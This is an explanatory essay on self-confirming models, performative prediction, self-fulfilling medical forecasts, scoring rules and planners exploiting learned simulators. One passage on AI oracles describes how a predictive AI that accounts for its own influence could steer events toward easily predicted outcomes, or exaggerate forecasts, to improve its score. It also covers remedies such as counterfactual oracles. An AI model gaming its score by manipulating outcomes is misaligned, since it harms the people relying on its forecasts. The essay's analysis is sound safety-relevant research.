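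Esponda and Pouzo point out, however, that for any fixed forecast by the public, the government's model is correct about every inflation rate. A government that knew the true equation but took the public's forecast as given would also choose 2.5%. Knowing the true equation helps only a government that can commit to zero inflation and get the public to believe it. So whether the model is false depends on what counts as an action. Its prediction of 6.25% is right if the action is a single surprise period of zero inflation, but wrong if the action is a lasting policy of zero inflation.

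### When the agent has a rival model

A government may stay in this trap even if it has the true equation on file as an alternative. Ba (2021) shows why in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, a later version of the work on switching between models. Ba's agent switches only when the rival model makes the whole record more probable by a set factor, such as 20. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the false model and the true one give the same probabilities for everything the agent sees, so new data no longer change the ratio between the probabilities they give the whole record. If that ratio is still below 20 at that point, the agent never switches.

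Ba's main example is an artist who chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2, at a cost of 0, 1.5 or 5. Revenue averages (effort + talent) × demand. The artist's talent is 1 and demand is 2, so an effort of 1 is best, with an average profit of 2.5.

Suppose the artist is sure of having a talent of 2 and has to estimate demand from sales. When revenue is disappointing, the artist blames weak demand, which makes effort look less worthwhile. At an effort of 0, revenue averages 2, which is exactly what the artist would expect with a talent of 2 and a demand of 1. If demand were 1, a unit of effort would bring in 1 at a cost of 1.5, so the artist makes no effort and earns 2. That unit would actually bring in 2. Overestimating talent has led the artist to underestimate the return on effort, and only the error about effort concerns an action the artist hasn't tried.

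An artist who is sure of having no talent makes the opposite mistake. At an effort of 1, revenue averages 4, so the artist infers that demand is 4, which makes an effort of 2 look better. At an effort of 2, revenue averages 6, so the artist infers that demand is 3, which makes an effort of 1 look better. Under this model the artist keeps alternating between the two, and no single level of demand fits all the sales. The artist therefore eventually switches to a rival model with the correct talent, however high the switching factor is. Ba suggests this is one reason overconfidence is more common than underconfidence.

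The overconfident artist can still switch before settling down. Ba proved that a model can survive comparison with every possible rival only if it initially gives the values that end up confirmed a probability of at least one divided by the switching factor. For a factor of 20, that is 5%. To see why, suppose the artist's model initially gives a demand of 1 only a 2% chance. A rival that gave that demand a 100% chance from the start would end up making the same predictions, but its early predictions would have been better. The record would become about 50 times as probable under the rival, so the artist would switch.

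This requirement favours simple, dogmatic models. A correct model with many unknown quantities spreads its initial probability across many possible values, so a crude false model can be harder to replace. Ba applies this to people who follow biased news media without fully allowing for the bias, and finds that a two-sided view of politics can outlast the more complex true one.

To keep confirming itself, a false model must also rate the current action above the alternatives by some margin. If it rates another action equally highly, small changes in belief will keep leading the agent to try that action, and the new data can then count against the model.

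Adding more rivals can make things worse. In another example, Ba gives an agent the true model, under which 22 outcomes are equally likely, and 22 rivals, each of which predicts a different outcome with near certainty. Whatever happens first, one rival gave it about 21 times the probability that the true model did, so an agent with a switching factor of 20 switches to that rival. All the rivals overstate the risk of a costly outcome under the agent's usual action, so the agent starts paying a small fee for a second action. All the models agree about the second action, so taking it provides no further evidence to tell them apart, and the agent pays the fee forever. Ba shows that a switching factor larger than the number of rivals restores the original result about which models can persist.

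One model can also replace another because it leads to better payoffs. In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2020) study a population in which models spread this way. There, a false model can resist a rival that fits the data better if the rival leads its users to choose an action with a lower payoff.

### Testing the model in use

An agent could also test its model directly, without waiting for a better one. Cho and Kasa compared several ways of doing this in Sargent's inflation model. They simulated a central bank that estimates the same kind of line as the government above, and subjected each version of the bank to the same sequence of shocks. Their parameters put the self-confirming inflation rate at 5%.

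Sargent's original bank re-estimates its line each period and gives more weight to recent data. Inflation stays near 5% for long stretches, then suddenly falls to zero and slowly climbs back. A fall begins when a run of unusual shocks happens to make the trade-off between inflation and unemployment look weaker, so the bank lowers its inflation target. The public adjusts its expectations, the predicted rise in unemployment doesn't happen, and the trade-off looks weaker still. Once inflation is at zero, the bank gradually relearns the trade-off from random shocks and brings inflation back to 5%.

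The second bank regularly tests whether the slope of its line is zero, and aims for zero inflation unless the test rejects a zero slope. Adding the test makes almost no difference. The correlation between inflation and unemployment is real, even though the bank can't exploit it, so the test soon rejects a zero slope.

The third bank starts with 50% confidence in the sloped line and 50% in a flat one, in which inflation has no effect and the best target is zero. It updates by Bayes' rule, favouring the flat line for a while but eventually becoming certain of the sloped one. The same would happen with the numbers in the earlier example. While the public's forecast stays fixed, the evidence for the sloped line over the flat one passes 20 to 1 in about 27 periods. The sloped line fits better because it captures the effect of surprises, even though the flat line leads to a better target.

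Only the fourth bank reached zero inflation and stayed there. It keeps one model until a statistical test rejects it, then picks a model at random, favoring those that have forecast well. While inflation was near 5%, the sloped line passed the test. When inflation began to fall by chance, the sloped line's predictions went wrong quickly enough for the test to reject it, and the bank switched to the flat line. The test can also reject the flat line, but it does so rarely by comparison that in practice the bank never switched back.

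The test therefore worked only because an experiment the bank wouldn't have chosen happened by chance. In Cho and Kasa's theory, as the bank updates its estimates more and more slowly, switches between models become very rare, and the bank spends almost all its time with whichever model is hardest to dislodge, which need not be the best one. In their second example, where the bank is unsure whether to interpret its data in a Keynesian or a classical way, the same procedure leads it to the wrong model.

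An agent might instead hedge against the possibility that all its models are wrong. The agent in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) does this, but its concern fades when a model explains past observations well. A self-confirming model explains them perfectly, so the agent has less and less reason to hedge against it.

Caution can help keep a false model in place. Suppose an agent thinks the risky option's chance of winning could be anything from 45% to 75%. If it uses the average, 60%, it tries the option. If it plans for the worst case, it values the risky option at 0.45 and takes the safe one, worth 0.5. Battigalli and colleagues showed in 2019 that aversion to this kind of uncertainty makes agents more likely to get stuck in a self-confirming equilibrium.

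Formenti extends the concept to players who fear that none of their models is correct, and finds that more caution no longer always means more ways to get stuck. Such players may distrust their predictions for both familiar and untried actions, so caution doesn't necessarily favour the familiar ones. The usual relationship returns if players see their own payoffs and doubt only what their observations leave open. Better feedback is a more dependable remedy, since Formenti proves that when players see more of what others do, the set of self-confirming outcomes can shrink but not grow.

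### Forecasters who know the test

These agents are all trying to predict well, but a forecaster who only wants to pass a test can do so without knowing anything about the subject. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed this in 1998 for calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Alvaro Sandroni proved a much more general result in 2003.

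Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain each day, and after a fixed number of days a tester passes or rejects the forecasts. To be fair to experts, the test must give anyone who announces the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni proved that for every such test, some method of choosing forecasts partly at random also has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the weather does.

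The proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster, whose goal is to pass the test, and nature, whose goal is to make the forecaster fail. If nature had to reveal its probabilities first, the forecaster could copy them and pass with a 95% chance, because the test is fair to experts. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, it doesn't matter who commits first in such a game if both sides can randomise. So the forecaster must also have a randomised strategy that does just as well without seeing nature's probabilities.

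Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result in 2008 to tests with no fixed end date, and to forecasters who must submit a complete theory on the first day. Their theorem covers tests in which a rejection on any day depends only on the weather and the theory's predictions up to then. They also found tests that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass. Such a test must use the theory's predictions for weather that hasn't happened yet when the tester rejects the theory.

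These theorems apply to the prediction check when it is fair to every possible true process, because the check uses only predictions about what actually happened. But they assume a forecaster who knows the test in advance, randomises in order to pass it, and has unlimited computing power, none of which is true of the driver's planner. The theorems matter more when the supplier of a model knows how the buyer will check it and gains if it passes.

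Later work relaxed the other assumptions. In 2008, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, and separately Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, showed that testers can do much better by comparing forecasters, provided one of them is informed. In 2009, Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving computational problems thought to be intractable. In 2010, Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Weinstein showed that a tester who can rule out some kinds of process in advance can design a test that ignorant forecasters fail. A tester who knows something about the weather, or can consult a second forecaster, is therefore in a much stronger position than one who has only a single record of predictions.

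### Checking states that the policy never visits

Economists can create the same problem when they solve their models by computer. Many now train a neural network to find how people in a model economy would behave. They simulate the economy under the network's current policy, measure how far that policy violates the model's equations, and adjust the network to reduce the violations. Schaab and Scheidegger (2026), in *Equilibrium World Models*, argue that the solution can be self-confirming. It satisfies the equations in the states the policy visits, but nobody has checked it after a rare disaster or under a policy the simulation never tried.

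To fix this, they generate ordinary, rare and hypothetical states from the model's own rules and enforce the equations on all of them. In a small growth model with rare disasters, this cut the violations in disaster states by about a factor of ten. A version without the method's other new component did almost as well, so nearly all of the gain came from checking more states. In a larger model with several countries, the new method reached a verified solution from nearly all of the random starting points, while the standard method never reached one.

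One of Schaab and Scheidegger's experiments reproduces the problem of the untried action. People in the model can pay for protection that makes a disaster less likely. A solver that estimates the future only under the action its policy already prescribes can't estimate the effect of more protection, so it sets protection to zero. When the estimate depended on the action as well as the state, the solver found the right amount of protection.

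Their check covers only the states they chose to include, as they acknowledge. It also relies on knowing the rules of the economy exactly, which economists do for a model they wrote themselves. It tests a solution against the model but doesn't test whether the model matches the world. If the driver's planner simulated a thousand trips down Quarry Lane, every one would end at the water, whether or not the real lane leads there.

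## Deployed forecasts that change their own outcomes

A traffic forecast can change the traffic it predicts, as it did when the planner's message jammed Station Bridge, whereas a map doesn't change where Quarry Lane leads. Comparing a forecast that affects the outcome with that outcome doesn't separate what the forecaster knew from how people reacted to the forecast.

### From a deployed model to its data

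Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for machine-learning models that change the data they are meant to predict. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. For example, someone who says "I apologize" performs the apology by saying it.

One of their examples is a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. Borrowers with a high predicted risk pay higher interest, which makes them more likely to default, and some applicants change their payment habits to look safer. A different model would lead to different interest rates and habits, and so to different data. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. The function D is called the distribution map.

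Let Risk(θ, D(θ′)) be the average error of model θ on the data that follow from deploying model θ′. There are two things the bank might aim for:

- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower error on the data it induces: Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every θ′.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error on its own induced data: Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every θ′.

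If a bank's model is stable, refitting it to the data produced by its use gives the same model back, so it passes the stability check. The government that settled on 2.5% inflation had reached a similarly stable point. Repeated refitting leads to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error measure is well behaved enough.

The bank can confirm from its own records that a model is stable, but to confirm that the model is optimal, it would have to know how borrowers would respond to models it has never deployed. This is the problem of the untried action again, applied to models instead of actions.

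### One, several or no self-fulfilling forecasts

The simplest case is a single forecast p of some event. Let the response function f(p) be the probability of the event once the forecaster has published p. A forecast is self-fulfilling if f(p) = p, which mathematicians call a fixed point. Depending on how people respond, there can be one such forecast, several or none:

| Situation | Response function | Self-fulfilling forecasts |
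|---|---|---|
| Some drivers avoid a bridge when they expect a jam | f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p | 60% |
| Depositors withdraw money when they expect a bank run | f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9) | 10%, 60% and 90% |
| A government prevents an outbreak whenever its forecast probability is above 50% | f(p) = 1 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 0 | None |

In the first case, repeated refitting leads to a forecast that matches the jam rate it produces. If the planner starts by forecasting a 90% chance of a jam, jams occur on 45% of days. Refitting lowers the forecast to 45%, and jams then occur on 67.5% of days. A forecast of 67.5% leads to jams on about 56% of days, and with further refitting the forecasts converge to 60%.

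The bank example is from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023). Suppose a newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the probability that results from publishing it. A forecast that starts at 50% gradually falls to 10%, and one that starts at 70% rises to 90%. Both final forecasts are accurate, although the bank and its depositors are the same in each case.

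The third case simplifies a Covid-19 example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025). An outbreak occurs if the published forecast gives it a probability of 50% or less, but not otherwise, so any single number the forecaster could publish is wrong.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this kind of feedback makes accurate economic forecasts impossible in general. But *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that in 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a self-fulfilling forecast exists if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. For a single event, suppose the probability is f(p) when the forecast is p. Then f(p) can't be below p when p is 0 or above p when p is 1, so if f is continuous, the two must be equal at some p from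 0 to 1. This argument doesn't apply to the outbreak example, because f jumps at 50%.

Random forecasts can handle the jump. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each week to choose between announcing 50% and 51%. Outbreaks follow in about half of the weeks, which is close to the average forecast of 50.5%. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always find random forecasts that are calibrated in this sense, even without knowing the response function. With a suitable algorithm, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of outcomes observed. The forecasts pass a test that treats 50% and 51% as nearly the same, but a tester who separates them finds that an outbreak followed every 50% forecast and no 51% forecast.

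Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can be useless. Suppose a bank run happens half the time when a newspaper forecasts a 50% chance of one, and every time when it forecasts 100%. Both forecasts are self-fulfilling, so the newspaper would be perfectly calibrated if it always printed either one. But always printing 50% would explain none of the variation in outcomes, and a forecast of 100% would always be right because it causes the run that ruins the bank.

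Outside such examples, the response function is usually unknown. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a prediction market can make its own forecast wrong if the forecast makes a candidate look so certain to win that supporters stay at home, or if it mobilizes the other side. The paper treats the size of the market's influence on real elections as an open question.

### Option prices and the Black–Scholes formula

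The best-known theory that helped to make itself true is a formula for pricing call options. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price by a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published the formula, which calculates what an option should cost from the share's price, the fixed price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility, a measure of how much its price moves. The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened the same year.

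The formula came to fit the exchange's prices well. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, argue that this happened partly because traders used the formula, rather than because it described a pattern that already existed. Traders used it to look for mispriced options. If an option cost more than the formula implied, a trader could sell it and buy shares to offset the risk, and such sales pushed the option's price down towards the formula's. Markets also changed in ways that made the formula's assumptions more accurate.

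Brisset dates the period of success they describe to 1973–1987. On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by about a fifth in a single day. The formula assumes that prices move in small random steps with constant volatility. If volatility is 20% a year, a typical day's move is about 1.3%, and the fall was about 16 times as large. After the crash, traders charged more than the formula implied for options that would pay out in another crash. To match those prices, the user has to enter a higher volatility for these options than for others on the same shares, which contradicts the formula's assumption of a single volatility.

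So traders' use of the formula could bring option prices closer to it, but couldn't make share prices move as it assumed. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, concludes that using the theory made it more true, but not "wholly or permanently true". MacKenzie also rejects the "crude claim", quoted in Healy (2006), *mackenzies engine*, that any formula would have come true if people with enough authority had proposed it.

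Even the formula's influence before 1987 is open to dispute. Mixon (2009) finds that some aspects of option pricing stayed the same when the formula arrived, because traders were already valuing and hedging options and the formula refined their methods. Some of its good fit may therefore not have resulted from its use. To measure its influence, we would need to know what prices would have been without it, which a record of accurate predictions doesn't show.

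### Accurate predictions that harm patients

In medicine, a prediction can remain accurate because acting on it did harm. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues show how in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023). Their main example is hypothetical but based on realistic medical assumptions.

A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients likely to live longest. Researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping. More of them now die within six months, as the model led doctors to expect.

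Hospitals often judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who survives above a randomly chosen patient who dies, with ties counting as half. Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. If everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survive. Under the new policy, 60 of the slow-growing group still survive, because radiotherapy doesn't help them, but only 20 of the fast-growing group do. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 even though 20 more patients die.

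Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *harmful* if some group of patients has worse outcomes under the new policy than under the old one. They call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. This is looser than f(p) = p, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. In the example, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived.

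A hospital that noticed this gap might refit the model, which is a common recommendation when a medical model's performance changes. The refitted model would predict 20%, and the hospital would keep withholding radiotherapy. The model would then pass both the prediction check and the stability check. Because the hospital would no longer be treating fast-growing tumours, it couldn't learn from new data what treatment would achieve. It could still learn this from the old records, but only if it had kept them and could rule out other changes in care.

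Whether a rise in AUC is good or bad news depends on what the model predicts and whom the hospital treated before:

| Predicted outcome and new policy | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome; treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Bad outcome; treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Good outcome; treat patients with the best outlook | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
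| Good outcome; treat patients with the best outlook | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example is in the last row. In the first row, an effective treatment brings high-risk patients' outcomes closer to everyone else's, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart and lowers the AUC.

In the last row, the harmful combination is the usual result. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a treatment helps every group, withdrawing it from patients with a poor outlook always harms them and never lowers the AUC. This is true however high the model's AUC was on historical data before deployment.

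They also checked whether the problem occurs only under extreme conditions by calculating AUC and patient outcomes for more than 4,600 combinations of patient mix, risk and treatment effect. In these combinations, treatment multiplied one group's odds of the outcome by between 0.4 and 2.5. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared at ordinary effect sizes, even after the researchers excluded treatments that don't help on average. Some of these models raised the AUC by more than 0.1. The problem also arose when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. Because the calculations use assumed numbers, they show that the problem is possible under ordinary conditions, but not how often it happens in hospitals.

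Calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, behaves differently. For any group of patients,

change in outcome rate = change in treatment × effect of treatment.

Here treatment is coded as 1 and no treatment as 0. A model that was calibrated before deployment stays calibrated only if the left side is zero for every group, which means that either the group's treatment didn't change or the treatment doesn't affect that group's outcomes. So if a hospital requires a model to be calibrated both before and after deployment, it will accept only models whose treatment changes have no effect on patients' outcomes.

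These results depend on restrictive assumptions. The model uses one feature with two values, such as fast or slow growth. The hospital previously gave a single treatment to everyone or to no one, and now gives it to patients above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same, and the hospital deploys the model once without updating it. Real hospitals usually treat some patients and not others, so the table can't be applied directly to them. The central warning applies more broadly, because accuracy after deployment doesn't measure the effect of the decisions that followed.

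### A useful forecast that looks refuted

The opposite mistake is to withdraw a model because its forecasts look wrong, when they look wrong only because people acted on them and prevented the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that people sometimes predict a medical condition in order to prevent it.

Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of a heart attack for each of 1,000 patients. Their doctors respond by prescribing a drug that halves the risk, and 150 patients have heart attacks instead of 300. The observed rate of 15% is about ten standard errors below the prediction, so the forecast fails the prediction check, even though acting on it prevented 150 heart attacks.

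The ranking gets worse too. If another 1,000 patients have a 10% risk and receive no drug, the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a case like this "beneficial self-defeating".

Refitting can then undo the benefit. The refitted model predicts a 15% risk for the first group. If doctors prescribe the drug only above 20%, they stop prescribing it, and the rate returns to 30%. The next refit raises the prediction back to 30%, and the cycle repeats.

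*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive-care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the model predicts 90%, these patients get extra care and only 20% die. Retrained on that outcome, the model predicts 20%, so they no longer get extra care and 90% die. With repeated retraining, the prediction keeps crossing the 70% threshold and never settles.

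### Scores that reward influence

Hudson's example also has a best-scoring forecast, and it is dangerous. Suppose the forecaster wants to minimise the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which is just low enough to prevent extra care, so 90% of the patients die. That forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points, but any forecast above 70% would be wrong by at least 50.

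Squared error is an example of a proper scoring rule. This means that a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting an honest probability. Influence breaks the guarantee. If the forecast is p and the true probability is q, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when q is 50%. If publishing p changes q, the forecaster may accept a larger first term to reduce the second.

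Suppose that forecasting an 80% chance of a bank run makes the true probability 80%, and that each ten points added to the forecast raise the true probability by two points. The 80% forecast is honest and has an expected squared error of 0.16. A forecast of 90% raises the true probability to 82% and has an expected squared error of 0.154. The forecaster therefore does best by exaggerating, even though an honest forecast is available.

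Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this problem doesn't depend on squared error. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the honest forecast scores best when forecasts don't influence outcomes. For every such rule, they found response functions whose only self-fulfilling forecast doesn't get the best score. They also showed that if the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-fulfilling, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero.

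They then put limits on the error. For a yes-or-no event and squared error, a best-scoring forecast that isn't 0% or 100% satisfies

p − f(p) = (slope of f at p) × (p − ½).

In the bank example, the slope is 0.2 and the forecast is 40 points above one half, so the error is eight points. The error can never exceed half the steepest slope, so the incentive to misreport is small when the forecast has little influence. Oesterheld and colleagues generated random response functions with five possible outcomes and found the best forecast for 948 of them. The average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors.

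A better scoring rule only partly solves the problem. For yes-or-no events, some rules keep the error as small as desired for any given limit on the response function's slope, but they must reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function with a given limit on its slope.

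When there are several self-fulfilling forecasts, the score can also favour an inaccurate forecast. In the earlier example with three self-fulfilling forecasts, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected squared error of 0.09. A forecast of 100% makes the probability of a run 94.6%, so its expected squared error is only 0.054, and a newspaper that cared only about its score would announce that a run was certain.

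This matters for oracles, which are proposed in AI safety as AI systems that only answer questions. Stuart Armstrong has examined what happens when an oracle's predictions help cause what they predict. An oracle that ignores its own influence and refits to past outcomes has no incentive to steer events, but it may still drift to the 90% forecast. An oracle that takes its influence into account can search for whichever answer makes the world easiest to predict. Limiting it to a short list of harmless answers reduces what it can cause, but also makes its predictions less informative.

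Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training the forecaster to match the outcome while treating the outcome as fixed, so that it isn't rewarded for making the event more predictable. If the forecaster can report any probability, any forecast that training settles on is self-fulfilling. Which forecast that is depends on where training starts, so a bank run is still possible even though the forecaster has no incentive to steer towards one.

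### Separating accuracy from influence

A forecaster can often avoid the conflict by making a separate forecast for each response. In the heart-attack example, the model could predict a 30% risk without the drug and a 15% risk with it. Both numbers remain correct whatever the doctors do. Boeken and colleagues prove that correct conditional forecasts exist if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it names and no hidden factor affects both the response and the outcome. If a patient reads "30% without the drug" and gives up smoking, the first condition fails, because the forecast has affected the outcome through something other than the drug.

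Conditional forecasts bring back the problem of untried actions, because only the forecast for the chosen response can be checked against data. A forecaster that wants a good score can exploit this. In an example that Hudson takes from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, a manager wants to choose the project more likely to succeed. Project A has a 50% chance of success and project B has a 25% chance. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it is honest, the manager chooses A, and the expected score is −0.69. If it falsely gives A a 20% chance, the manager chooses B and never finds out that the forecast for A was false. The expected score rises to −0.56 because B's outcome is more predictable.

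Hudson's solution is to have two forecasters compete, scoring each on its own accuracy minus its rival's. Steering the manager towards a predictable project now helps both equally, so neither gains. For each project, the manager believes the more favourable forecast, so either forecaster can prevent the other from making the best project look worse than it is. Hudson proved that if both forecasters know the true probabilities, then in equilibrium the manager picks the best project and the forecasts for it are honest. In a small simulation with eight actions, neural networks trained this way became more accurate across all actions. Without competition, they became better at predicting the chosen action but worse overall, and the user's payoff levelled off sooner and at a lower level.

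Boeken and colleagues propose another remedy, which is to score only the forecast's own error, (p − q)², and leave out how unpredictable the event was. Estimating this error requires two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, that follow the same forecast. The product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) then equals (p − q)² on average. A hospital can use two similar patients, but a newspaper can't use this method for a single bank run because it has only one outcome.

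A forecaster can also withhold some forecasts. Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed this in 2017 for what they called a counterfactual oracle. A random device occasionally hides the oracle's answer, and only the hidden answers count toward its score. Since nobody reads a hidden answer, it can't influence the outcome, so the oracle scores best by predicting what happens when nobody sees its prediction.

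A hospital using the heart-attack model could withhold the warning for 100 of the 1,000 patients, chosen at random. About 30 of those 100 (30%) would have heart attacks, which would support the forecast, compared with about 135 of the other 900 (15%). The difference between the two rates measures the benefit of acting on the warning. But the drug would have prevented about 15 of the heart attacks in the group that got no warning, so the design is easier to justify when nobody yet knows whether the warnings help.

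Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial that randomly selects which caregivers can use the model. In the radiotherapy example, 80 of every 200 patients would survive six months if their caregivers had the model, compared with 100 of every 200 if they didn't. The trial would reveal this harm even though the model's AUC had risen. Because it tests the policy as a whole, nobody has to work out how the predictions influenced each patient.

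Randomising forecasts helps separate their effect on outcomes from the effect of the data they are based on. Suppose a lender's model always gives the same prediction to applicants with the same finances. The lender then can't tell how much of their default rate comes from their finances and how much from the interest rate they were given because of the prediction. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that the data generally can't separate the two effects in such cases. Adding small random changes to the predictions makes it possible to separate them, because similar applicants then receive different predictions. The lender can use the results to estimate how people would respond to a new model before deploying it, a task close to off-policy evaluation.

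Sometimes the lender can estimate a prediction's effect without adding randomness. If a model sorts applicants into a few risk classes, the lender can compare those just above and just below a boundary, who are nearly alike but receive different predictions. With or without added randomness, the lender must have recorded the prediction each applicant received, because it can't determine the prediction's effect from finances and repayments alone.

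## Experiments with learned simulators in robotics and reinforcement learning

It is easier to see which errors an action test exposes in robotics than in lending. A lender's prediction can affect whether an applicant repays, but a robot's prediction about a cup doesn't affect how the cup slides. If the robot acts on the prediction and the cup doesn't end up where predicted, either the model was already wrong or the miss was due to chance. Researchers can also put the cup back and try a different action, which a bank can't do with a loan.

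The world models in these experiments are neural networks trained on recordings of actions and what followed them. Given the current scene and a planned series of actions, the network predicts the scenes that would follow, often as video.

### How a planner finds a simulator's errors

Suppose a robot considers 100 ways of lifting a cup, each of which works half the time. Its simulator is right on average, but its estimate of each plan's success rate contains a random error with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The highest of 100 such estimates is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the robot picks a plan with a predicted success rate of about 75% that actually works half the time. With 1,000 plans, the gap would be wider, because the highest prediction would be about 82% and the true success rate would still be 50%.

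A search for the plan with the highest predicted score can't distinguish good plans from overrated ones, so it favors plans for which the simulator is most overoptimistic. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that this is why making a simulator more accurate on average doesn't prevent bad failures.

Carrying out the plan exposes the error. The simulator predicts 15 successes in 20 attempts, but the robot gets about ten. If the prediction were right, the chance of ten or fewer would be about 1.4%. After refitting, the simulator no longer overrates that plan, so the robot tries another plan that the simulator overrates. Each round corrects an overly optimistic prediction, but plans that the simulator underrates stay at the bottom of the list and go untested.

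Yu and colleagues define the exploitability gap as the difference between the predicted and real value of the chosen plan, which is 25 percentage points in the example. They surveyed roughly forty recent studies of robot world models and found essentially none that reported this gap. About a dozen studies checked whether a simulator correctly ranks a fixed set of policies, or rules for choosing actions, by success. This test is easier because nobody has searched for policies that the simulator overrates. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, likewise warn that a simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for improving them.

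### Agents that collect their own data

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, measured how much it helps to act on a simulator's predictions and learn from the results. They tested DreamerV3, a widely used learning system that repeatedly acts in its environment and stores what happens, trains its world model on the stored data, and then trains its policy entirely on experience generated by the world model. They ran about 2,000 experiments on 31 tasks, including simulated walking, handling objects with a robot arm and simple video games.

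They compared three agents:

- The *Active* agent collected its own data.
- The *Passive* agent never acted during training. It had all the Active agent's data from the start.
- The *Tandem* agent never acted either. It trained on the same batches of data as the Active agent, in the same order, and differed only in the random numbers that its networks started with.

Both offline agents generally did worse than the Active agent, and the Tandem agent had the most trouble. If the task had been to classify photographs, the Tandem agent would probably have done about as well as the Active one. The Active agent's mistakes had led it to the places where its own simulator was too optimistic, so its data corrected those errors. A network with a different random initialization makes different errors, in places the Active agent had no reason to visit.

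In one task, the agent had to move a point through a maze, and only the Active agent reached the goal. The median location on its final path had been visited 650 times in the stored data, compared with 54.5 times for the Passive agent's path and 37 for the Tandem agent's. Once an offline agent entered an unfamiliar part of the maze, its simulator made worse predictions, which led to worse actions and took it further off course.

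Both the policy and the simulator contribute to the problem. Chen and colleagues gave the Tandem agent an exact copy of the Active agent's world model at every step of training. The Tandem agent still did worse than the Active agent, slightly in a hopping task and by a wide margin in a task with a four-legged robot. A simulator corrected with one policy's data can therefore still give misleading predictions for another policy.

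A little self-collected data was usually enough to fix this. When the Passive agent collected 2,000 steps of its own for every 20,000 steps of training, or 10%, it largely caught up with the Active agent. An adaptive version needed only 5.67% on average across the 31 tasks. Every 5,000 steps, it ran its current policy for four episodes and compared the simulator's error on those episodes with its error on the stored data. If the error on the new episodes was more than 1.35 times as large, the agent collected another 2,000 steps. In the examples the paper shows, the added data ranged from 0.5% in a Space Invaders game to 9.8% in a pick-and-place task. In effect, the agent used the prediction check to decide when to gather data, although the check also required acting in the environment.

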